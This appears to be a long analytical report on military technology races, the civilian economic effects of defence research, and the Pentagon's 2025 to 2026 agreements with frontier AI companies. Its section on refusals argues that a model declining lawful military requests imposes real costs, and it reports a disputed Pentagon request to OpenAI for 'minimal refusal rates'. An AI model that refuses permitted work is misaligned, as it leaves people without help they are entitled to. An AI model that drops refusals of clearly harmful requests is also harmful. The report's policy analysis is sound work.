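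*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. Imperial Germany commissioned its first modern battleship less than three years after Britain's *Dreadnought*. China, by contrast, struggled to match American stealth fighters despite foreign investment, trade and extensive espionage.

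A lead in complex weapons is hard to close because much of the knowledge needed to build them lies in engineers' own experience and skill. In Gady's interview with the Gillis, *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli lists errors that can ruin an aircraft, such as impurities in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong diameter. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Software is also prone to errors. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis gave the example of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code, which would mean almost 30,000 defects in a fighter with five million lines. China has since fitted its own engines to newer J-20s, so the difficulty delayed it for a long time but did not stop it.

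Besides technical difficulty, states that want to copy a weapon face export controls and intellectual property law, which keep them from getting the parts and processes they need, according to The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The article also criticises the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade, which lets some states buy weapons instead of copying them.

Drones are the hardest case for the Gillis' argument. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to build reliably and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Jamming has indeed been a severe problem in Ukraine, but both sides now use cheap drones in enormous numbers, build them largely from civilian parts and replace the ones they lose. Complexity protects a state's lead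 only while its rivals need the same complex weapon. In the interview, Gady raised the same issue with aircraft carriers, noting that the newest American carrier cost over $13 billion and an anti-ship missile at most a little over $1 million. Mauro Gilli answered that China was building carriers too, which suggests that it does not think missiles are enough.

The theory also applies less well to an AI model than to an aircraft. A thief who copies a jet's blueprints still has to build the jet, but a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are the finished product. The thief still needs chips to run the model and engineers to connect it to radars and weapons, and the Gillis' argument applies to that work.

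### Electricity, AI and the industrial base

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the race to invent or copy a technology first gets too much attention. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it did not. Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy, which requires schools, engineering professions and other institutions to adapt to them. He supports this with case studies of past industrial revolutions and statistical analysis, according to the University of Oxford's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

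Ding's argument is mainly about economic power, which he calls the "most fungible aspect of power" in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, since a rich country can turn wealth into armed force. Doing so takes time and political will. Japan became rich without seeking to match American forces, while the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years with a much smaller economy than that of the United States. Ding's theory therefore explains the balance between great powers over decades better than it explains who holds a particular weapon.

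Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea of general-purpose technologies to armed forces. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses and depends on other inventions to reach its potential. They argue that it changes warfare slowly, through many small applications and more productive factories, and that armies backed by strong civilian industry gain most. Their main case is electricity. Industry had usable electric generators in the 1870s, but American factories gained most from them only in the 1920s. By 1914 about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one central position. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, became a major part of warfare in the Second World War.

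Comparing Britain and Russia is one way to test the role of industry. Britain had large electrical companies and trained engineers, and its forces were very good at radio and at reading enemy signals in the First World War. The Russian military had sponsored electrical research for decades and made excellent electric mines, but Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans read its messages and took 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle.

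Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the result without any special role for electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones, so poverty or a backward navy cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison rests on two countries and one war, and it is weakened by Russia's dependence on Germany for submarine engines.

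Ding and Dafoe expect AI's largest military effects to come from logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing rather than from autonomous weapons. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the advances of the early 2010s, its full effects would not appear until around the 2050s. They also think a large supply of ordinary AI engineers will matter more to armies than a few star researchers.

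Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI driven by commercial firms might spread quickly to armies around the world and narrow the gap between the United States and China, though he also gave reasons why it might not. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo was not enough to electrify an army. In his book, Ding judges the United States "better positioned" to develop the necessary skills, according to a reviewer in Asia Policy (2025), who notes that the argument depends on AI being the next general-purpose technology.

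The date is the weakest part of the forecast because AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. In a scenario that economists now use, described below, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Armies would still need to change their training, supply systems and commanders' habits, and the need for such changes caused most of the Navy's fifteen-year delay over radio.

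### How rivals respond

A lead also shrinks because rivals spend more in response to it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, wrote down the simplest model of this between the world wars. Let x and y be the two states' military spending. Each year,

change in x = k × y − a × x + g

where k is how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a is the burden that its own spending puts on it, and g is its grievance, the hostility that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The rival has an equation of the same form.

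If the two states are identical, they spend the same amount, and spending stops changing when kx − ax + g = 0, so x = g / (a − k). With a burden (a) of 1 and a grievance (g) of 10, each state spends 20 if the reaction (k) is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.9. If the reaction is 1 or more, spending never settles. When the states differ, spending settles only if the product of their burdens exceeds the product of their reactions. The table shows each state's spending when both start from zero and adjust continuously.

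| Reaction (k) | After 5 years | After 10 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | never |
| 1.1 | 65 | 172 | never |

After five years, a race that will settle at 100 looks much like one that will never settle, so an observer in the middle of a race may be unable to tell which kind it is.

The false "missile gap" shows that spending can also rise when a state overestimates its rival's weapons. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961 analysts reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States went on to build 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967.

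Richardson's model can include this error if each state reacts to what it thinks its rival spends. Suppose one of the identical states with a reaction of 0.5, which settle at 20 each, thinks its rival spends twice as much as it does. Its spending then settles at 40. The rival judges spending accurately, but reacts to the increase and settles at 30. One state's mistake therefore raises total spending from 40 to 70. Correcting the mistake later may not bring spending back down if factories and voters have come to depend on the money.

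The rest of the missile race fits the model less well. The American total stopped growing in 1967, while the Soviet total passed it around 1970 and reached about 1,600 by the mid-1970s. If the United States had been reacting to Soviet numbers, it should have built more missiles. Instead, it put several warheads on each missile, which a model with a single quantity for each state cannot represent.

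AI spending looks even less like two states matching each other. US private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in 2023 and China's was $7.8 billion, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). In 2024 the US figure rose to $109.1 billion, nearly twelve times China's, according to *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025). US investment therefore rose by about $42 billion and Chinese investment by perhaps $1.5 billion.

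These figures are a poor test, however. They leave out much of China's effort, including an $8 billion national AI fund and Alibaba's $52 billion three-year plan. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, whatever they would like to spend. Private investors also respond to expected profits and to other firms, so their spending might have risen just as fast if China had no AI industry. Two years of data are too little to separate these causes.

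Historians and political scientists have made similar complaints about military applications of the model. Two countries' budgets can rise together because both economies are growing, or because each ministry asks for last year's budget plus a little more. Richardson's equations closely fitted his own data, but those covered only the spending of two European alliances from 1909 to 1913. The model also leaves out deliberate choice, since in it neither government looks ahead or negotiates. Richardson himself described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think.

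### Cutting safety to arrive first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models rivals who think ahead. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates this model.

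A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory by somebody else is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, and d is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, the leader chooses

safety = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

The runner-up could overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, where s is the leader's safety level and d is the leader's advantage. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − d. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. It accepts defeat as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − d, which means that s is no greater than d / e. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.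 With the same advantage and an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. With an advantage of only 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it is 90%.

In this model, a large lead lets a team be cautious, and a close race between bitter enemies is the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding more teams can increase the danger. More information can increase it too, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. Governments that hope to calm a race by being open about their progress could therefore make it more dangerous.

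In later work, developers bear the risk of their own unsafe choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but may suffer a setback that costs them their own gains. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful, which grows stronger the longer the race lasts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of paid volunteers in a similar position. They chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, which built up a private risk of at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. Their opponent's choices, how the first rounds had gone and the fear of falling behind also mattered. Unlike governments, the volunteers had no advisers, treaties or time to reconsider, so governments might behave differently.

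*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hurt everyone, its size may not affect a state's decision to race. Suppose that whoever deploys the AI, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that does harm D to each state. Going first is worth W − 0.2D to a state, where W is the gain from winning, and letting its rival go first is worth −L − 0.2D, where L is the loss from coming second. Going first is better by W + L, which doesn't depend on D, so the state races however bad the catastrophe would be.

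D cancels out only if the rival would deploy anyway. If waiting cut the chance of the rival deploying to one half, it would be worth −0.5L − 0.1D, and racing would be better only if W + 0.5L were greater than 0.1D. With W and L both at 10, a state should wait if D is above 150. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects in this way to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It argues that states overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one government's restraint affects another's, which cannot be settled with a model.

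*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which companies choose their speed instead of their level of safety. Three AI companies take 18 months to get from automated machine-learning engineering to an AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. Most of the difference comes from the contest to be first, since a company that slows down alone gives up part of the prize to its rivals.

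The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose to race at that speed. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule could change if companies raced that fast, but it is not evidence that they will. The estimate also assumes that the danger ends when the most advanced AI arrives, and that extra time produces useful safety research.

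Gan uses the model to judge the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they work, so in the model each company still gains as much by hurrying. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. If all the companies published their discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals would read the discoveries too, so a government that wants a lead over them has good reason to object.

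China may not be racing in the way many American officials assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that secrecy and technology controls have not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. China's private intentions may differ, and the United States has misjudged a rival before, as with the missile gap.

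## What defence research does to the civilian economy

Defence research that gives a state no lasting lead over its rivals may still make it richer if civilian firms benefit from it. Economists disagree about how often this happens, because defence funding can either increase or reduce private research.

Defence research can lead firms to spend more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in. Suppose the company building the Army's microwave truck has an idea for a cheaper phone-mast amplifier. The amplifier would earn $25 million, but developing it requires a $30 million test laboratory, so the company does not pursue it. Once the Army contract has paid for the laboratory, developing the amplifier becomes worthwhile. A contract can also help a firm that cannot borrow enough for research, or teach its engineers things that they later take to other firms.

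Defence money can also draw scarce engineers away from civilian work, an effect called crowding out. Suppose private firms employ all of a country's 1,000 microwave engineers for $200 million a year, and the Army then spends $20 million a year hiring from the same group. If nobody else can do the work, pay rises by 10%, and the firms' $200 million now buys only 909 engineers. The other 91 have moved to defence, and the country does no more research overall. Private spending has not fallen, so an economist who looked only at spending would miss the loss to civilian research. If engineers can move in from other industries or abroad, pay rises less and total research grows.

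### Defence budgets as an experiment

The effect of public research funding on private research is hard to measure because governments choose which industries to support. If they help struggling industries, public money will seem to discourage private research, and if they back growing ones, it will seem to encourage it. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) avoid this problem by using changes in defence budgets, which mostly follow wars, elections and threats rather than the prospects of particular industries.

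Their working paper, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), last revised in 2020, gives the method in detail. One data set covers 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. In simplified form, the economists estimated

log of private R&D = a × log of public R&D a year earlier + output, industry and country effects

where private R&D is research that firms both do and pay for, public R&D is research that firms do with government money, and a is the percentage change in the first when the second rises by 1%. To find the part of public R&D that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects, they calculated

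predicted defence R&D = industry's usual share of defence R&D × country's total defence R&D

The economists predicted each industry's defence R&D by multiplying its usual share of defence research, taken from American and French data, by the country's total. Spain, for example, raised its military research spending after a conservative government took office in 1996. If aerospace usually gets 30% of defence research and the total rises from €1 billion to €1.5 billion, predicted defence R&D in aerospace rises from €300 million to €450 million, regardless of how Spanish aircraft makers are doing. They then used only the changes in public R&D that tracked changes in this prediction, a technique called instrumental variables.

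On average, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led firms to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on R&D. The working paper's preferred estimate is 5.2%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 9%, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. An older figure of 4.3%, still cited in places such as a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank, comes from the paper's first draft.

In a second data set, which covers some 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015, a 10% increase in public money raised a firm's own research spending by 1.2%. This estimate comes from comparing each firm with itself before and after it received the money, and it is only weakly significant. The effect on a whole industry may be larger because one firm's contract also prompts its competitors to do more research.

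These percentages translate into very different sums. At French averages, an extra euro of public money led to 85 cents of private research. In American aerospace, where the state pays for much of the research, $3.0 billion of defence R&D in 2002 led firms to spend about $1.9 billion, or 64 cents per dollar. The same method gives $6 per dollar at the average for the OECD countries, because public money is a small part of research in most industries and a 10% increase in it is therefore a small sum. The $6 figure is a poor guide to the effect of another billion dollars in an industry that already depends on defence contracts.

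Moretti and colleagues also checked whether the money funded more research or just higher pay. In France, the number of research workers rose about as much as research spending, and pay rose much less, which suggests that firms could find more engineers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on spending, because most of it comes from simple correlations and the estimates that use the defence instrument are mostly too imprecise to help.

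Expected state orders for weapons were probably not the main reason firms spent more on research. The economists tested this explanation by looking at defence spending that had nothing to do with research, such as soldiers' pay and purchases of existing equipment. It did not predict firms' research spending.

Defence R&D raises productivity modestly. If an industry's defence R&D rises permanently by 1% of its value added, its total factor productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and capital) grows by 1.06% a year instead of 0.98%. American defence R&D rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, so they do not conclude that it is the best way to promote innovation.

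### Places that had wartime contracts

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, followed the results of defence research for much longer. They used the contracts of OSRD, Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, to identify 3,137 patented inventions it had funded. They then divided the United States into clusters, each a technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, and compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher and lower shares.

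Before 1940, patenting grew at the same rate in the clusters that later received more OSRD money as in the others. During the war it jumped in the clusters with more OSRD money, dropped back when the war ended, and then climbed for twenty years. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD money. The most striking case is Middlesex County, where OSRD paid for the radar laboratory at MIT. Its patents in communications and computing rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, and in 1965 were still more than ten times their 1935 level.

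Gross and Sampat conclude that this growth happened because the war brought together enough engineers, firms and laboratories in one place to attract others. New firms started there, and existing ones moved in from other counties. The wartime inventions themselves did not cause the growth, since hardly any of it came from patents that cited OSRD inventions or from the later patents of OSRD's contractors. Cold War research money went to many of the same places, but clusters that got little of it grew about as much as those that got a lot.

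Some of the local gain was a loss elsewhere. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD money, and the whole effect comes from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. To see whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50% more. War damage in Britain and France does not explain this, unless it hit those technologies harder than others.

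OSRD may also have picked fields that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat respond that it chose projects to win the war, with little thought for later civilian demand. That is plausible, but fields where scientists can make fast progress for an army are likely to be promising in peacetime too.

### Weaker evidence from the whole American economy

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) is much less encouraging about defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens went through the budgets of the Defense Department, NASA and three other agencies since the Second World War and identified large changes in research funding that did not result from the state of the economy. They then tracked American productivity over the 15 years after each change, separating defence from non-defence research.

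Non-defence research had very high returns. A 1% increase in the stock of government research raised business productivity by about 0.2% after 8 to 15 years, and Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return at 140% to 210%. On their estimates, 1% more non-defence research capital raises output by about 0.06%. That capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, so a 1% increase costs 0.039% of GDP. By this rough calculation, each extra dollar adds about $1.50 to output every year.

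They found some evidence that defence research raised productivity between two and eight years after the money was voted, but none after that. Their estimates of the long-run return vary so much with the method that they call the results inconclusive, so a long-run gain remains possible. For each extra dollar of defence research capital, firms' own research capital rose by as much as 85 cents after about five years, but later fell by as much as 88 cents.

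*The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025) studies military spending as a whole, using 125 years of American data. After an unexpected rise in that spending, private investment and productivity fell at first (investment for about four years, according to the paper's 2022 draft). They then recovered and kept rising, and in the long run GDP grew by more than a dollar for each dollar spent. Ten years after the rise, research was the only kind of public spending that was still higher, and Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the long-run gain to it.

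This seems to contradict Fieldhouse and Mertens, but Antolin-Diaz and Surico did not separate defence from civilian research. Their measure of public R&D rises with the Moon landing as well as with the Manhattan Project and Reagan's missile shield, so the gain they found could come partly or mostly from civilian programmes. Their 125 years of data also contain only eight separate 15-year periods.

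### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What changed | What they measured | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Defence R&D in OECD countries and French firms | Firms' own research, productivity | One year |
| Gross and Sampat | OSRD research in the 1940s | Patents, by place and technology | To 1970 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US research budgets since the war | Productivity of all US business | 15 years |
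| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | US military spending since 1890 | GDP, productivity, investment | 15 years |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Moretti and colleagues measure the effect a year after the money arrives, when Fieldhouse and Mertens also find crowding in. Moretti and colleagues' method would hardly detect a later reversal.

The studies also measure different things. If a French firm wins a defence contract and hires engineers from a rival, a comparison of the firm with itself over time will include its gain but not the rival's loss, whereas a measure of the whole economy includes both. Patents record inventions, which may raise productivity much later or never.

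Secrecy probably explains some of the gap between defence and civilian research, because firms cannot build on results they are not allowed to read. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, such as engineering a particular missile, while extra civilian money went more to basic research, which more people can use. OSRD's work had lasting effects even though it was also applied and much of it was secret. Unlike most missile upgrades, it involved radar, electronics and medicine when those fields were young, and many of its scientists took what they knew into civilian jobs within a few years.

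The type of defence research therefore probably matters more than the total amount. The Air Force award study suggests the same on a much smaller scale, since open competitions helped firms find investors and narrow ones did not.

### Semiconductors

Military research money, military purchases and private investment all contributed to the development of the microchip. During the war, radar researchers needed purer germanium and silicon for their detectors. Gross and Sampat find that OSRD funded an unusually large share of American patents in semiconductors, among other fields. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, drew on this wartime research when it invented the transistor in 1947, but paid for the work with its own money. The Army then helped to pay for pilot production lines at several companies.

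The armed services also tried to choose the next technology, and chose badly. By the late 1950s a circuit could contain thousands of separate transistors that workers had to wire together by hand. The Army backed standard modules that clipped together, and the Air Force backed an attempt to grow whole circuits as single crystals, but the industry adopted neither method. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments in 1958 and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959 used company money to invent the integrated circuit, which puts all the components on one chip.

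The first integrated circuits cost far more than the parts they replaced, so hardly any civilian firm wanted them. The US government bought them because weight matters more than price in a missile or a spacecraft. In 1962 it bought practically every integrated circuit that American firms made, mostly for the Air Force's Minuteman II missile and NASA's Apollo guidance computer. By 1968 its share of purchases was little more than a third, and the average price had fallen from about $50 to less than $3.

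These early orders mattered because chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose a chip costs $50 to make when the industry has produced 10,000, and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 30%. After four doublings, at 160,000 chips, it costs $12. If computer makers will pay no more than $12, somebody else has to buy the 150,000 chips in between at a higher price. A private firm could sell them at a loss, but competitors could then hire its engineers and enter the market without taking that loss themselves.

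Private firms took over quickly. In the mid-1960s Fairchild cut its prices below its costs to attract civilian customers, betting that volume would bring the costs down. Intel, which Noyce co-founded in 1968 with private capital, developed its first microprocessor for a Japanese calculator company. Gross and Sampat also think Silicon Valley's growth owed more to what happened after the war than to OSRD.

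Without the missile and the Moon programme, the integrated circuit would probably still have found customers, but some years later. The case is also unusual because, as Moretti and colleagues point out, most increases in defence purchasing go to existing technology. This fits their finding that purchases other than research do not raise firms' research spending. A study that counts only research budgets would miss most of what the state did for chips, because much of its support came through purchases.

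### When the benefits reach rivals

The civilian benefits also reach other countries. Moretti and colleagues found that when other countries raised their public R&D by 10%, firms in the same industry at home raised their own research by 1.5% to 9%, depending on how the economists measured closeness between countries. German chemical firms, for example, do more research when the US government pays American chemical firms to do it. These estimates are less reliable than the domestic ones, because the economists had no instrument for foreign public R&D, and the top of the range is higher than their estimate for the effect of a country's own public R&D.

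All the countries in the data are OECD members, and most of them are American allies. The United States may gain from stronger German industry. The results do not measure how much American research helps firms in China or helped firms in the Soviet Union.

When defence research also benefits a rival's economy, its value to a state depends on whether the state wants wealth or relative power. Suppose a rival's economy is 70% as large as the state's, and defence research raises the state's output by 0.2%. If the rival also gains 0.2%, both are richer and the rival's economy is still 70% as large. If secrecy halves the rival's gain, that figure falls only to 69.93%. Keeping civilian benefits from a rival therefore hardly changes the balance of economic power. If secrecy also halves the gain at home, the figure stays at 70% and both economies are smaller than they would have been without secrecy.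 Secrecy makes more sense for the weapon itself, where a lead of a few years can matter.

A rival also has to be able to use what it learns, which Ding emphasises in his argument about diffusion. The Soviet Union copied American computers but stayed years behind. Japan did far better with the transistor. The company that became Sony licensed it from AT&T's manufacturing arm in the 1950s and used it in radios, and other Japanese firms followed.

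By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were selling more memory chips than American companies were. Japan was an ally, but the Pentagon worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. From 1987 it paid about $100 million a year, through DARPA, to Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers that worked on better manufacturing methods.

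## What defence contracts buy from frontier AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offered two-year agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). These companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The maximum for each company is about $100 million a year, roughly what the Pentagon spent annually on Sematech. The chipmakers in Sematech needed the help, whereas the AI companies' investors had already paid for the technology the Pentagon wanted.

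### Public and private money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest of the four to compare with the Pentagon because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.31 billion, making it the largest stock-market debut on record, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). Rai's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, which is more than $200 million a day.

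| Anthropic's money | $ billion | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | 1.16 | 17% |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 1.2% |
| Share sale, November 2026 | 81.3 | 0.25% |
| Future computing commitments | 518 to nearly 900 | 0.02% to 0.04% |

The last row is a range because Anthropic blacked out the total in its public filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes the lower figure to Reuters, which worked from an earlier confidential prospectus. It also quotes a MarketWatch estimate of $807 billion, which includes spending Anthropic may never have to make. Rai gives the highest figure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that computing power from one supplier will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month from December.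 The whole Pentagon agreement would pay for about two days of that.

The agreement mattered more to Anthropic financially when it signed, because its revenue has grown fourteenfold in a year. The Pentagon may also spend less than the $200 million maximum. For Google, whose parent company took in about $350 billion in 2024, the money was negligible from the start.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of GDP that would be worth more than $120 billion a year today. American private investment in AI was already close to that in 2024, at $109.1 billion, and in November 2026 Anthropic alone raised $107.3 billion through a public and a private sale of shares. Private investment in AI has therefore reached about the scale of the Manhattan Project, and is probably well above it by now. However, Anthropic will spend its money over several years, and investors are funding competing commercial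 products, whereas the Manhattan Project developed one product for one customer.

### What a late buyer gives up

OSRD chose the problems that its radar researchers worked on, and the first integrated circuits suited missiles and spacecraft because the government was almost their only buyer. Frontier AI companies found commercial customers before military ones. Military agencies had supported AI research for decades, but that gave them no rights over products that companies later built with money from other sources.

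A defence ministry pays much less for a model already developed for commercial customers than for one built for the ministry alone. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and the company sells it to thousands of firms. A ministry might then pay $100 million a year to use it, which is 2% of the development cost. If the ministry were the only customer, it would have to cover the whole $5 billion, as it does with a fighter aircraft.

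In exchange, the ministry has less control over the product. The company decides what to train the model for and which requests it should refuse, and writes the terms of use. A permanent licence, which OSRD's contracts provided, would not solve this. A radar set from 1943 was still useful in 1945, but a frontier model usually falls behind within a year, so the ministry depends on the company's next model too.

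The ministry also loses the power that comes from being the only customer. If the Pentagon stops buying a fighter, the aircraft maker may have to close the factory. If it cancels an agreement with Anthropic worth $100 million a year, the company loses about 0.1% of its revenue. The Pentagon can do far more damage by telling the thousands of other companies it buys from to stop using Anthropic's product, as it tried to do in 2026.

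### What the four agreements contain

The text of the agreements became public in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", under the flexible agreements that the Pentagon uses for such work.

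Much of what the Pentagon bought was information. Each company promised access to its best language models, and briefings on how well they perform and what they may be able to do next. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon can give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis. The companies also forecast the risks of their upcoming models so that new abilities do not surprise the Pentagon.

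This exchange gives the buyer some of the knowledge it would have had as a funder. A DARPA manager sees results at every milestone, while an ordinary customer sees only what is on sale. But the exchange also lets sellers advise the buyer on how much it needs their product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts have tended to stress risks that suit them, such as an arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessors, but they usually cannot see a company's unfinished models.

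Later versions of the agreements added products and services that the government redacted before releasing the documents. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move the tools onto its classified networks, and Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed. OpenAI's amendment, dated 27 February, provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the combatant commands that run operations. It also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section.

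Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the agreements cast doubt on the companies' promises to stay out of autonomous weapons, because the companies agreed to refine models for "autonomous systems". That phrase could cover supply drones as well as weapons, so the agreements alone do not prove that any company broke its promise.

### The clause about refusals

Developers train language models to decline some requests, but how often a model should refuse depends on who is asking. A model that won't discuss explosives may suit the public but is little use to a bomb disposal team. If military staff sent a model 50,000 lawful requests a day and it refused 2% of them, staff would have to rephrase the question or do the work another way 1,000 times a day.

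In one of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that OpenAI accepted the clause. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement leaves it out. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the signed version contained the clause. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

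The change of story is suspicious, but a records office could easily have released the wrong version, and the paper of 6 February may refer to a later text with the same number. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide one. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.

### From Project Maven to "any lawful use"

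Technology workers had protested against military AI before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and hired Google to help. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

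The protest changed Google's policy but did not stop the project. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. According to CDAO, the Pentagon now gives its staff access to AI models through platforms that include the Maven Smart System. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google removed its restrictions on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

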